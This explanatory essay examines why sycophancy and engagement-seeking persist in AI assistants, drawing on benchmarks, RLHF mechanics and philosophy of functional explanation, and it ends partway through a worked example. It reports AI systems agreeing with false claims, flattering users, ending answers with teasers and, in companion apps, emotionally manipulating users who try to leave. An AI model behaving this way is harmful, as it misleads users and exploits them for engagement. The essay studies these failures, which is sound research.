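# Why sycophancy and engagement-seeking persist through AI training: explanations by consequences

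## Sycophancy, engagement-seeking and how AI assistants are trained

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which generate text piece by piece in reply to a user. Users and researchers have complained for several years about two patterns in these replies, sycophancy and engagement-seeking. Sycophancy is, roughly, agreement or praise that goes beyond what the facts support. Engagement-seeking is anything in the replies that keeps the user talking for longer than necessary to complete the task.

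Suppose a user says that Nice is the capital of France and asks for help with a school trip there. A sycophantic assistant agrees that Nice is the capital and starts on the itinerary. The claim about Nice is an example from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), but the reply is invented. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) gives a real example of engagement-seeking, from a study of apps that their makers market as friends or partners. When a user wrote that it was time to head out, one companion answered, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing."

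A common explanation for sycophancy and engagement-seeking is that they persist because somebody gains from them. Users enjoy the agreement, and developers keep their customers. This explains the behaviour only if those gains influence the system that produces the replies, and that depends on how developers train it.

### What the words cover

In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters powerful people in the hope of getting something. AI research has mostly dropped this motive from the definition. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output, because researchers in most studies can't observe an intention behind it. Sycophancy here therefore means an assistant's tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied view, work or conduct beyond what the facts or sound judgment support.

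Cheng and colleagues use the term social sycophancy for excessive affirmation of a user's actions, perspective or self-image, as distinct from agreement with a factual claim. In their example, a user writes that they think they did something wrong, and the assistant replies that they did nothing wrong and that their actions make sense. If the user was at fault, this reply flatters them even though it contradicts their stated belief.

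Engagement-seeking is behaviour that prolongs or multiplies a user's interactions beyond what the user's task requires. This term, too, does not imply any intention in the model. The behaviour occurs in general assistants as well as companion apps. MediaCat UK reported on a March 2026 Reddit discussion in which a user showed a ChatGPT answer about a haircut. The answer was incomplete because it ended by hinting at "one very specific mistake" that stylists make, without naming the mistake.

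An ordinary offer of further help differs from engagement bait, though the border is blurry. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* (2026), a post by a researcher about to join Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, tried to separate the two by counting plain answers, offers of related work and bait separately. GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, offered extra work in about 71% of 201 replies and produced no bait. Some of those offers were surely useful, but ending replies with them that often is still close to engagement bait.

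Sycophancy is easy to confuse with politeness and warmth, which concern manner rather than content. An assistant can kindly tell a user that the capital of France is Paris. In practice, manner and content affect each other. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more sycophantic, a result that only makes sense if warmth and sycophancy are different things.

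An assistant can legitimately defer to a user who knows better or has the right to decide. It does nothing wrong by agreeing with a user who is right, and it improves its answer if it drops a wrong one when the user objects. A user's opinion can also be evidence. For questions without an agreed answer, Atwell and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a shift towards the user's view should count as sycophancy only if it is larger than an ideally rational reasoner would make on the same evidence. Applying this definition requires deciding what the rational shift would be, which is often disputed.

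Plain error is easier to separate from sycophancy, at least in principle, by removing the user's opinion from the prompt. A model that answers "Nice" when asked only for the capital of France has the fact wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) therefore excludes failures that occur even when the prompt gives no sign of what the user believes.

### Each behaviour without the other

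Sycophancy and engagement-seeking can occur separately. An assistant that confirms a user's wrong sum in one line is sycophantic but doesn't prolong the conversation, while the haircut teaser prolongs the conversation without agreeing with anyone. Some companion apps go further and oppose the user outright. One reply that De Freitas and colleagues collected described the companion grabbing the user by the arm, followed by "No, you're not going."

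*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) scored 14 models separately for sycophancy and for "user retention", which in this benchmark means fostering a sense of friendship with the user. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, showed sycophancy in 1% of its test conversations and retention behaviour in 84%. The averages for all 14 models were 13% and 77%. These are old models, and the researchers designed the prompts to provoke bad behaviour. Retention in this sense is also only related to engagement-seeking, and it may or may not prolong a chat. The scores do show that low sycophancy on one set of prompts doesn't rule out other behaviour that ingratiates a chatbot with its user.

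Sycophancy and engagement-seeking can also coincide. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found that conversations tended to continue for longer after certain messages, including those in which the chatbot ascribed grand significance, even after allowing for how far along the conversation already was. Ascribing unearned significance is a form of flattery. The finding is a correlation, however, and a person already absorbed in a conversation may both prompt such messages and stay longer.

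### What the benchmarks measure

The first empirical studies of sycophancy used questions with a right answer and tested whether a model would answer incorrectly to agree with a view the user had stated. The term has since broadened, as Ye and colleagues document in a review of 70 papers published between 2023 and 2026. Researchers began applying it to feedback that shifts to match the user's preferences and to the repetition of a user's mistakes. Atwell and colleagues extended it to questions with no settled answer. Meanwhile, a group led by Myra Cheng added emotional validation, indirectness, acceptance of the user's framing and moral endorsement. By 2026 another team had classified sycophancy as a form of deception because it can leave users with false beliefs.

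Ye and colleagues classify sycophantic replies by whether they respond to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether they do so openly or through framing, omission and tone. Open agreement with a checkable error appears in 44 of the 70 papers, but open praise of the user's traits appears in only 12, and tacit praise, such as lowering one's standards for the user, appears in only one.

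The same team asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Nearly all of them (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they agreed much less about which behaviours are sycophantic. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deference conveyed by tone averaged 0.21, close to neutral. The reliability of a single researcher's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would mean that all the researchers rated alike.

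There are fewer tests for engagement-seeking. De Freitas and colleagues sent 1,200 goodbyes to six companion apps after chats in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the user's messages. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation in 37.4% of cases on average, while the sixth, designed for wellness, never did. For general models, *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a check for "engagement hooks", tactics that extend a conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for.

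| Test | What the model receives | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| SycEval | A user's objection to its factual answer | Giving way to the objection |
| ELEPHANT | Open-ended requests for personal advice | More validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing than people show |
| Action endorsement, Cheng and colleagues | Advice questions, harmful plans, and 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community judged to be in the wrong | Explicit approval of what the user did |
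| DarkBench, Kran and colleagues | 660 prompts that aim to provoke bad behaviour | Any of six manipulative patterns, each with its own score |
| EUDAIMONIA, Huang and colleagues | 969 opening messages, taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations | Breaking any of nine rules, with separate checks for deference, flattery and engagement hooks |
| Farewell audit, De Freitas and colleagues | A goodbye after four exchanges | Any of six tactics for delaying the user's exit |

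Tests this different can be expected to give contradictory results for the same model. SycEval ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers, while ELEPHANT ranks it as the least. Ye and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the tests measure. SycEval tests whether a model abandons its answer when users dispute it on factual questions, while ELEPHANT tests whether it affirms users in personal matters, and they suggest that training against the first behavior may not affect the second. That is plausible, but Gemini has many versions, so some of the reversal could come from comparing different models. GPT-5 is a clearer example. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it had made changes to reduce sycophancy in that model, but ELEPHANT still found it substantially sycophantic when users asked for advice.

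Model rankings also change with the length of the conversation. On the opening messages of EUDAIMONIA, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 have the fifth- and sixth-lowest violation rates. In conversations of two to five turns, they fall to 11th and 14th, mainly because flattery and artificially human speech become far more frequent. The benchmark's headline figures combine all nine rules, including one about disclosing that the user is talking to an AI, so they do not measure sycophancy alone. The lowest was 13.8%, for xAI's Grok 4.7 in September 2026.

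### From raw text to a released assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Each error slightly changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. The text is full of people agreeing, flattering and prolonging their goodbyes, so a model can acquire both sycophancy and engagement-seeking before anyone has reacted to its output. Reactions to earlier assistants can still influence pretraining, because web text now includes conversations with them, some of which people presumably posted because they liked or hated the reply.

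Next, the developer fine-tunes the model to imitate example answers written by people or other models, so the model picks up the writers' taste. If the writers soften their corrections, the model learns to do the same, regardless of how this affects readers.

Next come preference comparisons, in which a rater reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Now a person is reacting to what a model wrote, and that reaction can change a later version of the model. But the rater is usually not the person with the problem. A contractor who prefers the comforting answer to a stranger's marital quarrel will never live with the result. Developers also use other models to do some of the rating.

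People cannot rate every reply that training calls for, so the developer uses their comparisons of pairs of replies to train a reward model. The model gives each reply a score and predicts which of two replies people would prefer. In the widely used Bradley-Terry version, which Shapira and colleagues describe, this prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. The model predicts an even split among raters when the scores are equal, and predicts that about 73% will choose the higher-scoring reply when the scores differ by one.

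In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more probable. A penalty keeps the model from straying too far from the base policy, its distribution over responses before this step. The process from the comparisons onwards is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). No person needs to read anything during the last step, and the raters' reactions affect it indirectly, through the reward model. If agreement with false claims scores higher than correction, training can produce more such agreement, as Shapira and colleagues prove under stated conditions. For code and mathematics, the reward can instead come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, and a rater's approval then doesn't directly affect the reward.

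Before release, developers run benchmarks on candidate versions and ask testers for their impressions. People at the company use the results to decide whether to ship a version, train it further or drop it. The results need not change the model's parameters.

A released assistant also has a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the user normally does not see, which can introduce behaviour after training has finished. ChatGPT's teasers of March 2026 may be an example. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* reports that a question known for drawing teasers produced none in 450 runs on GPT-5 models without a system prompt. Another 864 runs, on general questions and with models from three companies, also produced none. On the ChatGPT website, the teasers seemed to appear on several models at once and to disappear from all of them together. This counts against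 reinforcement learning as the direct source, but does not settle the matter, because the runs did not test the suspected prompt itself and its author acknowledges that training may have made the models prone to the habit. TechRadar reported that OpenAI took steps to reduce such phrasing, and according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), the default model in May 2026 avoids unnecessary follow-up questions when users want casual advice.

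People using an assistant click thumbs up or down, cut conversations short or extend them, and come back or cancel. A developer can use these signals in the next round of training, use them to guide product changes, or ignore them. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company does not measure success by time spent but does pay attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. Return rates can influence what managers decide to build, but they affect the model's parameters only if someone uses them in training.

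Of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 88.7% agreed that RLHF or similar preference training is the primary cause of sycophancy, and 74.5% agreed that users prefer sycophantic replies. If assistants flatter people because people like it, as these two opinions together suggest, then that liking must affect how assistants are developed. It could do so through raters' choices, testers' impressions, users' clicks and return visits, or developers' decisions about what to ship. Which of these routes, if any, makes the behaviour's consequences part of its cause?

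## What it takes to explain a behaviour by its consequences

A cause comes before its effect. If an assistant calls a weak business plan brilliant, the user's pleasure and any subscription renewal that results come after the praise, so neither can have caused that particular praise. Still, "it flatters people because they like it" sounds like an explanation, and people explain religions, schools and bureaucracies in the same way. Philosophers and social scientists have argued for decades about when such explanations work. Much of the argument was about Marxism, but the same difficulties arise with AI training.

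### How an effect can help to explain its cause

In an essay in Roemer's collection *Analytical Marxism* (1986), the social theorist Jon Elster solves this puzzle by explaining a pattern of behaviour instead of a single event. Behaviour at one time can have consequences that maintain similar behaviour later. For example, praise in June can result in part from the pleasure that earlier praise gave in March, though not from the pleasure that the June praise gives.

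Selection is one way this can happen. If flattering replies score well in the first thousand rounds of reinforcement learning, the model flatters more in the next thousand. Each score comes after the reply that earned it and before the replies it influences, so every cause precedes its effect. "The model flatters because flattery scores well" is a fair short explanation, as long as it refers to the scores of earlier replies.

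This is a consequence explanation, which explains something by its tendency to have a certain kind of effect. It is also functional if that effect benefits someone or something. A high score doesn't in itself benefit anybody, so flattery can become more common in training through its effect on the score even if neither the users nor the developer gain from it.

### Elster's conditions

Elster set strict conditions for functional explanation in social science. According to his book *Explaining Technical Change* (1983), a behaviour's function for a group explains the behaviour only if five things are true:

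1. The behaviour has the effect in question.
2. The effect benefits the group.
3. The people who produce the behaviour do not intend the effect.
4. The group does not recognise the effect, or at least does not recognise that the behaviour causes it.
5. The effect maintains the behaviour through a feedback loop that passes through the group.

The feedback loop is the most important part of the explanation, because a benefit that doesn't affect later behaviour can't be a reason why the behaviour continues. Elster's shorter 1986 definition keeps the benefit, assumes a feedback mechanism, and still distinguishes functional explanation from explanation by intended consequences, but it does not mention recognition.

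Deliberate design fails these conditions because the designer intends the effect. Suppose a manager tells engineers to end every answer with a teaser so that users stay longer. The teasers are there because the manager wanted longer chats and believed teasers would produce them. Because that belief came first, it explains the teasers even if users find them irritating and leave. An explanation by intention therefore needs no feedback loop. The ChatGPT teasers of March 2026 might be an example if they came from a system prompt, though whoever wrote it may have wanted useful follow-up questions and got teasers instead.

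The requirement that nobody recognises the benefit is hard to apply to AI companies, because they measure what their users do. A developer might test two versions of an assistant and find that the more flattering one keeps more users. If the managers release that version because they know flattery made the difference, they have recognised the benefit, and the explanation is no longer functional by the 1983 conditions. If they release the same version knowing only that more users stayed, and never find out why, the case can satisfy all five conditions.

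Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025) take a looser view in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*. They regard the intentions of designers and decision makers as key elements in many histories of selection, but think they are neither necessary nor sufficient for one. This view suits AI better, because earlier flattery helps to cause later flattery whether or not the managers understand their own figures. The important distinction is between a decision that responds to the effects of earlier flattery and one based only on a guess about future effects.

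### The missing mechanism

Elster's main complaint is that social scientists find a benefit and treat it as a sufficient explanation. In *One Hundred Years of Marxist Social Science*, an essay in the London Review of Books, he sees nothing absurd in functional explanation, provided that someone can describe how the consequences feed back on their cause. He criticises Marxist sociologists who explain crime and schooling by their stabilising effect on capitalism, with crime providing scapegoats and schools turning children into docile workers. Even if schools do make workers docile, these sociologists would still have to show how that docility keeps the schools as they are, for example because employers notice it and press the government for more schooling of the same kind.

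Without a mechanism, the benefit could be an accident, or the behaviour and the benefit could have a common cause. In Roemer's collection, Elster illustrates the common cause with a case adapted from the historian Paul Veyne. The subjects of ancient rulers resigned themselves to their position, which was useful to the rulers. On Veyne's account, people in a severely unequal society make peace with their position without any help. Severe inequality also makes their resignation useful, because moderate inequality would not have led them to revolt. So resignation occurs exactly when rulers need it, but their need does not explain it.

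The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended Marx's theory of history as a set of functional explanations, thought such an explanation could succeed before anyone knew the mechanism. In his example, an industry's small workshops grow into large factories, or give way to them, and the larger scale lowers the cost of a given output. Cohen argues that if scale grows when, and only when, growth would cut costs, it is plausible that scale grows because growth cuts costs. We can have good reason to believe this without knowing whether managers planned the growth or cheaper producers drove out more expensive ones.

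Cohen also answers the puzzle about time. The savings come after the growth, but even before anybody built larger factories, it was true that they would save money in that industry, and he takes this earlier fact to be the cause. A generalisation that links such a fact to the growth is called a consequence law, and Elster writes its form as "If (if A, then B), then A." Here A is the growth of factories and B is the saving, so under this law factories grow whenever their growth would save money.

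Cohen agrees that a benefit alone proves nothing. He imagines ten communities, each about to fall apart because it has no religion. A prophet visits all ten, but only one accepts his teaching, and only that one survives. Its members converted because they liked the prophet's looks, not because the community needed a religion.

The factories can test both men's views. Suppose that Cohen's law holds in fifty industries. Banks might lend more to industries with expensive machines, which are good security, and the loans would let firms expand. Expensive machines also cost less per item when they produce more. Factories would then grow where growth saves money, but the loans would cause the growth, not the savings. Cohen could answer this objection by comparing industries that borrow on equal terms but save different amounts from scale. If growth still followed the savings, he would have good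 evidence that the two are connected, even without having traced how.

Elster points out that a sound law can still give the wrong explanation of a single case. A factory might have grown because its owner wanted to outdo his brother, even though competition would have forced him to expand a year later. Finding out why that factory grew requires looking at what happened there.

By 1986 Elster accepted that Cohen's proposal was hard to fault in principle, but he still had practical objections. There are often too few cases to support a law. The rise of capitalism, for example, seems to be the only instance of the law that would explain it. He thought that looking for the mechanism was a better use of research time than collecting more instances. He also found "beneficial" too vague, while "optimal" may be too demanding because it is hard to tell whether an arrangement is the best possible.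 He conceded that demanding the whole feedback loop was "excessively purist", but considered it the only viable research strategy in practice.

These practical objections have a lot of force for AI. A few companies make the leading assistants using similar methods, so their models are far from independent cases. But the mechanism is unusually open to experiment, because researchers can train the same model twice with different rewards. No such experiment is possible for the rise of capitalism. Outsiders can see less of what happens inside a company, and Cohen's kind of evidence may be all they have there.

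A researcher may also know only part of a mechanism. Elster describes a loop in which able people rise out of an exploited class and make the regime more prosperous. Prosperity creates more openings, and it makes the regime look legitimate, so people try to better themselves instead of rebelling. Their ambition and the new openings then produce more social mobility. A researcher who knows only that mobility occurs where it would bring prosperity can improve the explanation by adding the later links, and once they are all in place, it is an ordinary causal explanation. A similar chain could start with flattery that pleases users, who come back and pay. Even if this were true of every assistant on the market, it would not explain why any of them flatters without a link from the payments to whatever makes the next model flatter.

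### Selected effects and role functions

People often use the word "function" without meaning to explain why something exists. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa therefore separate two uses. A thing's proper function, or selected effect, is an effect that explains why the thing is there, because it was selected for that effect in the past. A role function is what a part now contributes to a larger system, regardless of why it is there. If someone uses a knife to tighten screws, that becomes the knife's role function, but people don't keep making knives for that reason.

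The philosopher Robert Cummins developed the best-known account of role functions in 1975. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* describes it as starting with something a system can do and working out what each part contributes to it. The heart's function is to pump if researchers are explaining circulation, and to make a noise if they are explaining the sounds of the body. Critics object that this account attributes functions too easily, since even a bit of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to work as a one-way valve would have one.

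Cummins was not trying to explain how the dirt got there, so the objection may not trouble him much. It would be a serious problem for anyone who used a role function to explain why something is there. Flattery could help a companion app keep its subscribers, and so have a role function in the business, even if the model learned it from novels and chat logs and nobody ever deliberately kept or removed it. McLaughlin (2000), in *Feedback Mechanisms and Their Beneficiaries*, reports a similar worry about biology among philosophers who define functions by their history. They worry that a benefit with no connection to natural selection may have nothing to do with how the trait that brings it originated.

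A role function can become a selected effect. Suppose the app's developer replaces the model several times, each time choosing the candidate that retains the most subscribers. The fifth model may then flatter users because flattery helped retain subscribers in the first four. This kind of selection doesn't require the behaviour to reproduce. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa count differential retention, in which some variants stay and others go, as well as differential reproduction.

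### Selection for and selection of

Even a real history of selection does not show which property made the difference. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a child's toy, a closed cylinder containing balls of several sizes. Horizontal partitions divide the cylinder into levels, and the holes in them get smaller towards the bottom. Balls of the same size have the same colour, and the smallest ones are green. When a child shakes the toy, only the green balls reach the lowest level.

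The toy selects green balls, but only because they are small. If the child painted the small balls red, they would still fall to the bottom, and a large green ball would stay at the top. In Sober's terms, there is selection for a property that causes success and selection of whatever comes along with it. The toy therefore selects for smallness, and greenness is a by-product.

Sycophancy could be a by-product in the same sense. Suppose that raters prefer warm replies to cold ones, and that the warm replies they see agree with the user more often. Training would then select for warmth, and agreement would come with it. In an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, training for warmth made models more sycophantic. This makes such a link plausible but does not show what raters respond to. To separate the two, a researcher could show raters pairs of equally warm replies, one of which agrees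 with the user while the other corrects them.

The result would matter for reducing sycophancy. If raters care about warmth, a developer could add kind but honest corrections to the replies they compare, which might break the link between agreement and high ratings. But raters who want agreement for its own sake would still choose it over a kind correction.

The problem is worse when a company chooses between whole models, because each model is a large bundle of properties. A version chosen because it writes better code may also flatter more, and its release would not show that flattery had helped it. *Does teleology hang on in Venice*, a blog post on evolution, says that nobody in biology has real warrant for claiming that selection favoured a particular trait without a major study during and after the event.

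### Benefits that explain resilience

In the explanations discussed so far, a benefit explains a behaviour only by contributing to it. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2000) defends a more modest kind of explanation, in which a benefit explains a pattern's resilience, meaning its capacity to return after being disturbed. He pictures a ball rolling straight between two rows of posts. The ball never touches the posts, so they don't explain why it rolls straight. But they would send it back if something pushed it sideways, so they explain why its course is secure, even if nothing ever pushes it.

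His social example is golf clubs. Suppose that members join and keep paying because they like golf, and that the business contacts they make there have never influenced anyone's decision to join or stay. The contacts could still make the clubs resilient, since members who left when the fees went up might miss the contacts and come back. The contacts would then explain why the clubs can survive a rise in fees, but not how the clubs began or why they have lasted until now.

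Pettit thinks that critics of functionalism need this kind of explanation themselves. Many of them prefer rational-choice theory, which explains behaviour by people's pursuit of their own interests. Outside markets, people often act from habit or a sense of what is proper, without calculating. According to Pettit, the theory can apply to social life in general only if it is legitimate to explain the resilience of behaviour. Self-interest can then matter even when people act from habit, because they would start to act on it if the habit went too far against their interests. If rational-choice theorists can explain behaviour this way, it is difficult to object when functionalists do the same.

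Applied to AI, the argument means that profit could make sycophancy hard to remove even if it didn't produce it. A model might pick up the habit from its training text without the developer ever having thought about it. If the developer then removed the habit, lost customers and put it back, the loss would have acted like one of Pettit's posts. OpenAI's restoration of a warmer model after users complained is the sort of event to look for. After that, users' reactions help explain why the warmer model is available, as well as why it is resilient.

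Claims about resilience are easy to make because they concern what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. A company that lost customers after removing flattery might accept the loss, or win them back with better answers, rather than restore the flattery. Unless such a change has been observed, someone who claims that profit protects sycophancy needs other evidence of how the company would respond.

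### Three questions about sycophancy

Part of the confusion over benefits arises because the question "Why are assistants sycophantic?" can mean several things. In *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, Ylikoski (2001) argues that an explanation tells us why one thing happened instead of a particular alternative. If the alternative changes, the explanation may change too.

In Cohen's example of the godless communities, the one that survived adopted a religion because its members liked the prophet's looks. All the communities still in existence have a religion, instead of only one in ten, because the godless ones fell apart. Religion's effect on stability is therefore essential to explaining why only believers are left, even though it is irrelevant to the conversion.

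There are at least three such questions about sycophancy:

- **Why does it appear?** The alternative is a model that never flatters or gives in. Pretraining text may be enough to produce the habit, whether or not anyone gains.
- **Why does training increase it?** The alternative is a model that is no more sycophantic after an optimisation step than its base policy was before it. An explanation has to find something in that step, such as a reward that favours agreement.
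- **Why does it survive from one release to the next?** The alternative is a new version that has lost it. Here the developer's choices matter, including what it measures and what it tries to correct.

An answer to one of these questions can leave the others open. If raters' preferences double the rate of sycophancy in training, they don't explain the sycophancy that was already there or why the company released the resulting model. Most of the experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed agreed that preference training is the primary cause of sycophancy, but "cause of sycophancy" could refer to its first appearance, its growth in training or its survival.

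Survival is the hardest to identify, because a behaviour can be present in every release without anything passing it on. Each new model might learn to flatter independently, from similar text and raters. Or a company might try hard to remove sycophancy and fail. In either case sycophancy persists in the everyday sense, and the developer's profit may have nothing to do with it.

### Testing the claim about developers

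The popular claim that sycophancy persists because it benefits developers is plausible partly because it is so short. Written out, it needs several premises:

1. Sycophantic replies bring developers a benefit that more honest replies would not bring, such as longer subscriptions.
2. This benefit influences how developers train, choose or release their models.
3. That influence makes later models more sycophantic than they would otherwise be.
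4. It does so because of sycophancy itself, and not because of another property that comes along with it.
5. Without the benefit, sycophancy would decline over successive models.
6. Therefore, sycophancy persists because it benefits developers.

A critic can accept that developers profit and still reject the rest of the argument. Five tests also follow from the premises. They apply equally to raters, users and competition between companies, and to both sycophancy and engagement-seeking.

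Whether a behaviour has a benefit depends on what it is compared with and the period considered. A flattering assistant may earn more than a rude one but less than a polite, honest one. Elster complains in Roemer's collection that Marxists could stop tracing consequences wherever it suited them. Flattery that raises ratings this week might damage a company's reputation by next year, so anyone free to choose the period can find a benefit or a loss.

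**Who benefits?** Elster also noticed that the beneficiary in Marxist explanations was sometimes the ruling class and sometimes society in general. Explanations of sycophancy can shift in the same way between users who enjoy a reply, raters who approve of it and companies that earn money from it. Marxists explained labour-saving inventions by the interest of capital in keeping wages down, and Elster objected that only individual capitalists can see and act, not capital itself. The word "developers" is similarly loose, because the people in an AI company who watch subscriptions may not be the people who train the reward model. A gain to the company explains the model's behaviour only if it reaches somebody who can change the model.

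A behaviour's benefit can explain why the behaviour persists only if the benefit affects a model's parameters, its system prompt or the choice of which model to release. OpenAI looks at return rates, for example, but they have such an effect only if somebody acts on the figures.

**Is this effect what the process selects for?** As Sober's toy illustrates, evidence of a path is not enough to answer this. The evidence must also separate sycophancy from the warmth, length, confidence or general competence of the same replies, and separate the effects of sycophancy from one another. Raters might choose an agreeable reply because it pleases them, or because they share the user's mistake and believe the reply is right. Training would favour agreement in both cases, but it would do so because agreement pleases raters only in the first.

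**Would the behaviour fade without the benefit?** A person may drop a habit that no longer benefits them, but a released model's parameters stay the same until somebody changes them. The test therefore compares later models, some of which developers have trained or chosen without the benefit in question. If those models flatter as much as the others, the benefit is probably not what sustains sycophancy. Elster's point about single cases complicates this inference, because removing one cause may let another produce the same behaviour, just as competition would have forced the jealous factory owner to expand anyway. A company might stop training on users' ratings and find that its paid raters reward flattery just as strongly. Sycophancy would then persist, even though users' ratings may have sustained it before.

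## How rater approval becomes sycophancy in preference training

Raters' approval influences a model's behavior in a well-documented way. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." One reply could confirm the guess, while another could explain that muscle cannot turn into fat. If raters tend to pick the confirming reply, RLHF can make replies like it more common, even on questions no rater has seen.

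Preference training can reinforce any other property of a reply in the same way, including its accuracy. Whether training produces more sycophancy therefore depends on what raters choose, how the reward model generalises from their choices, and how strongly training optimises for high scores.

### What raters choose

Much of the later research builds on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 Anthropic study by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. The team sampled 15,000 pairs of replies from the HH-RLHF dataset, in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful reply in each pair. They had GPT-4 compare the two replies on 23 features, such as which was better written and which agreed more with the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen when the other features were equal.

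No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always first. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win. The statistical model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, so the 23 features probably capture much of what can be predicted about these choices.

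Because the estimate holds truthfulness and style constant, it is some evidence that raters respond to agreement itself. But it depends on GPT-4 having labelled the features correctly, and an unlisted feature could still explain the result.

The team also tested raters on 266 common misconceptions, comparing a reply that convincingly agreed with the user against two corrections, one bare and one with an explanation. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

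The 95% figure overstates the problem in ordinary training, because each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts and the reply it was compared with gave no reasons. The human raters were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they could not look anything up, so some of their votes for the sycophantic reply may have been honest mistakes.

A newer study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), separates agreement with users who are right from agreement with users who are wrong. It analyses preference data from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (votes by members of the public on an open website) and Community Alignment (choices by annotators in five countries). An AI grader judged whether the user's claim was valid and how far each reply endorsed it. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the chosen reply was more agreeable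 than the rejected reply, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. Part of the preference for agreement is a preference for correct answers, since a good reply to a user who has the facts right will usually agree with them. But voters in Chatbot Arena favoured agreement most strongly where the user's moral claim was invalid, while the Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly the other way. The preference for agreement therefore depends on who rates, which replies they see and what the developer asks them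 to judge.

Even raters who only want correct answers could make a model sycophantic. If most users in the data are right, agreeing with them is usually correct, and a reward model might learn to reward agreement in general. It would then give high scores to answers that agree with users who are wrong. In Sober's terms, the raters would be selecting for correctness, and agreement with false claims would be a by-product. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised this possibility but did not train a model on the data to test it.

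### The same reward model, different results

Sharma and colleagues also looked at what happens when a model's replies are optimised for a high score. In one method, best-of-N selection, a model writes N replies to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N increases the optimisation pressure without changing the model that writes the replies.

Researchers used Claude 2's reward model, which was trained partly on human preferences, to select among as many as 32 replies from an earlier Claude model. As the number of replies to choose from grew, the selected replies less often changed an answer to suit the user's beliefs or repeated a user's mistake, such as naming the wrong author of a poem. A better reward model would have reduced both kinds of sycophancy further. When the researchers added a request for truthful answers before the conversation being scored,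 the same reward model consistently selected less sycophantic replies.

By contrast, during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model came to repeat users' mistakes more often and to tailor its feedback on their arguments more closely to their opinions. It was already sycophantic when this stage began, so raters' approval in this stage cannot explain all of its sycophancy.

Repetition of the user's mistakes fell under one method and rose under the other, even though both used the same reward model. These results do not fit a simple rule that optimising for human preferences increases sycophancy. Any explanation has to predict the direction of the change as well as its size.

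### How rewards change the replies

Shapira and colleagues derive the direction mathematically. If reinforcement learning strikes the best possible balance between earning high rewards and staying close to the base policy, the new probability of a reply *y* to a given prompt is

$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

Here π_base(*y*) is the reply's probability under the base policy, *r*(*y*) is its reward, and β is the optimisation pressure. Training multiplies each old probability by a weight, *e* to the power β*r*, that grows with the reward. Dividing by *Z*, the average weight under the base policy, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

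Suppose that in 20% of its replies the base policy agrees with the user that muscle turns into fat, and in the other 80% it corrects the user. Agreement gets a reward of 1, correction gets 0.5, and β is 2. The weight for agreement is *e*², or about 7.39, and for correction it is *e*¹, or about 2.72. Multiplying the old shares by these weights gives 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48 for agreement and 0.8 × 2.72 = 2.17 for correction. Agreement's new share is 1.48 out of 3.65, or about 40%.

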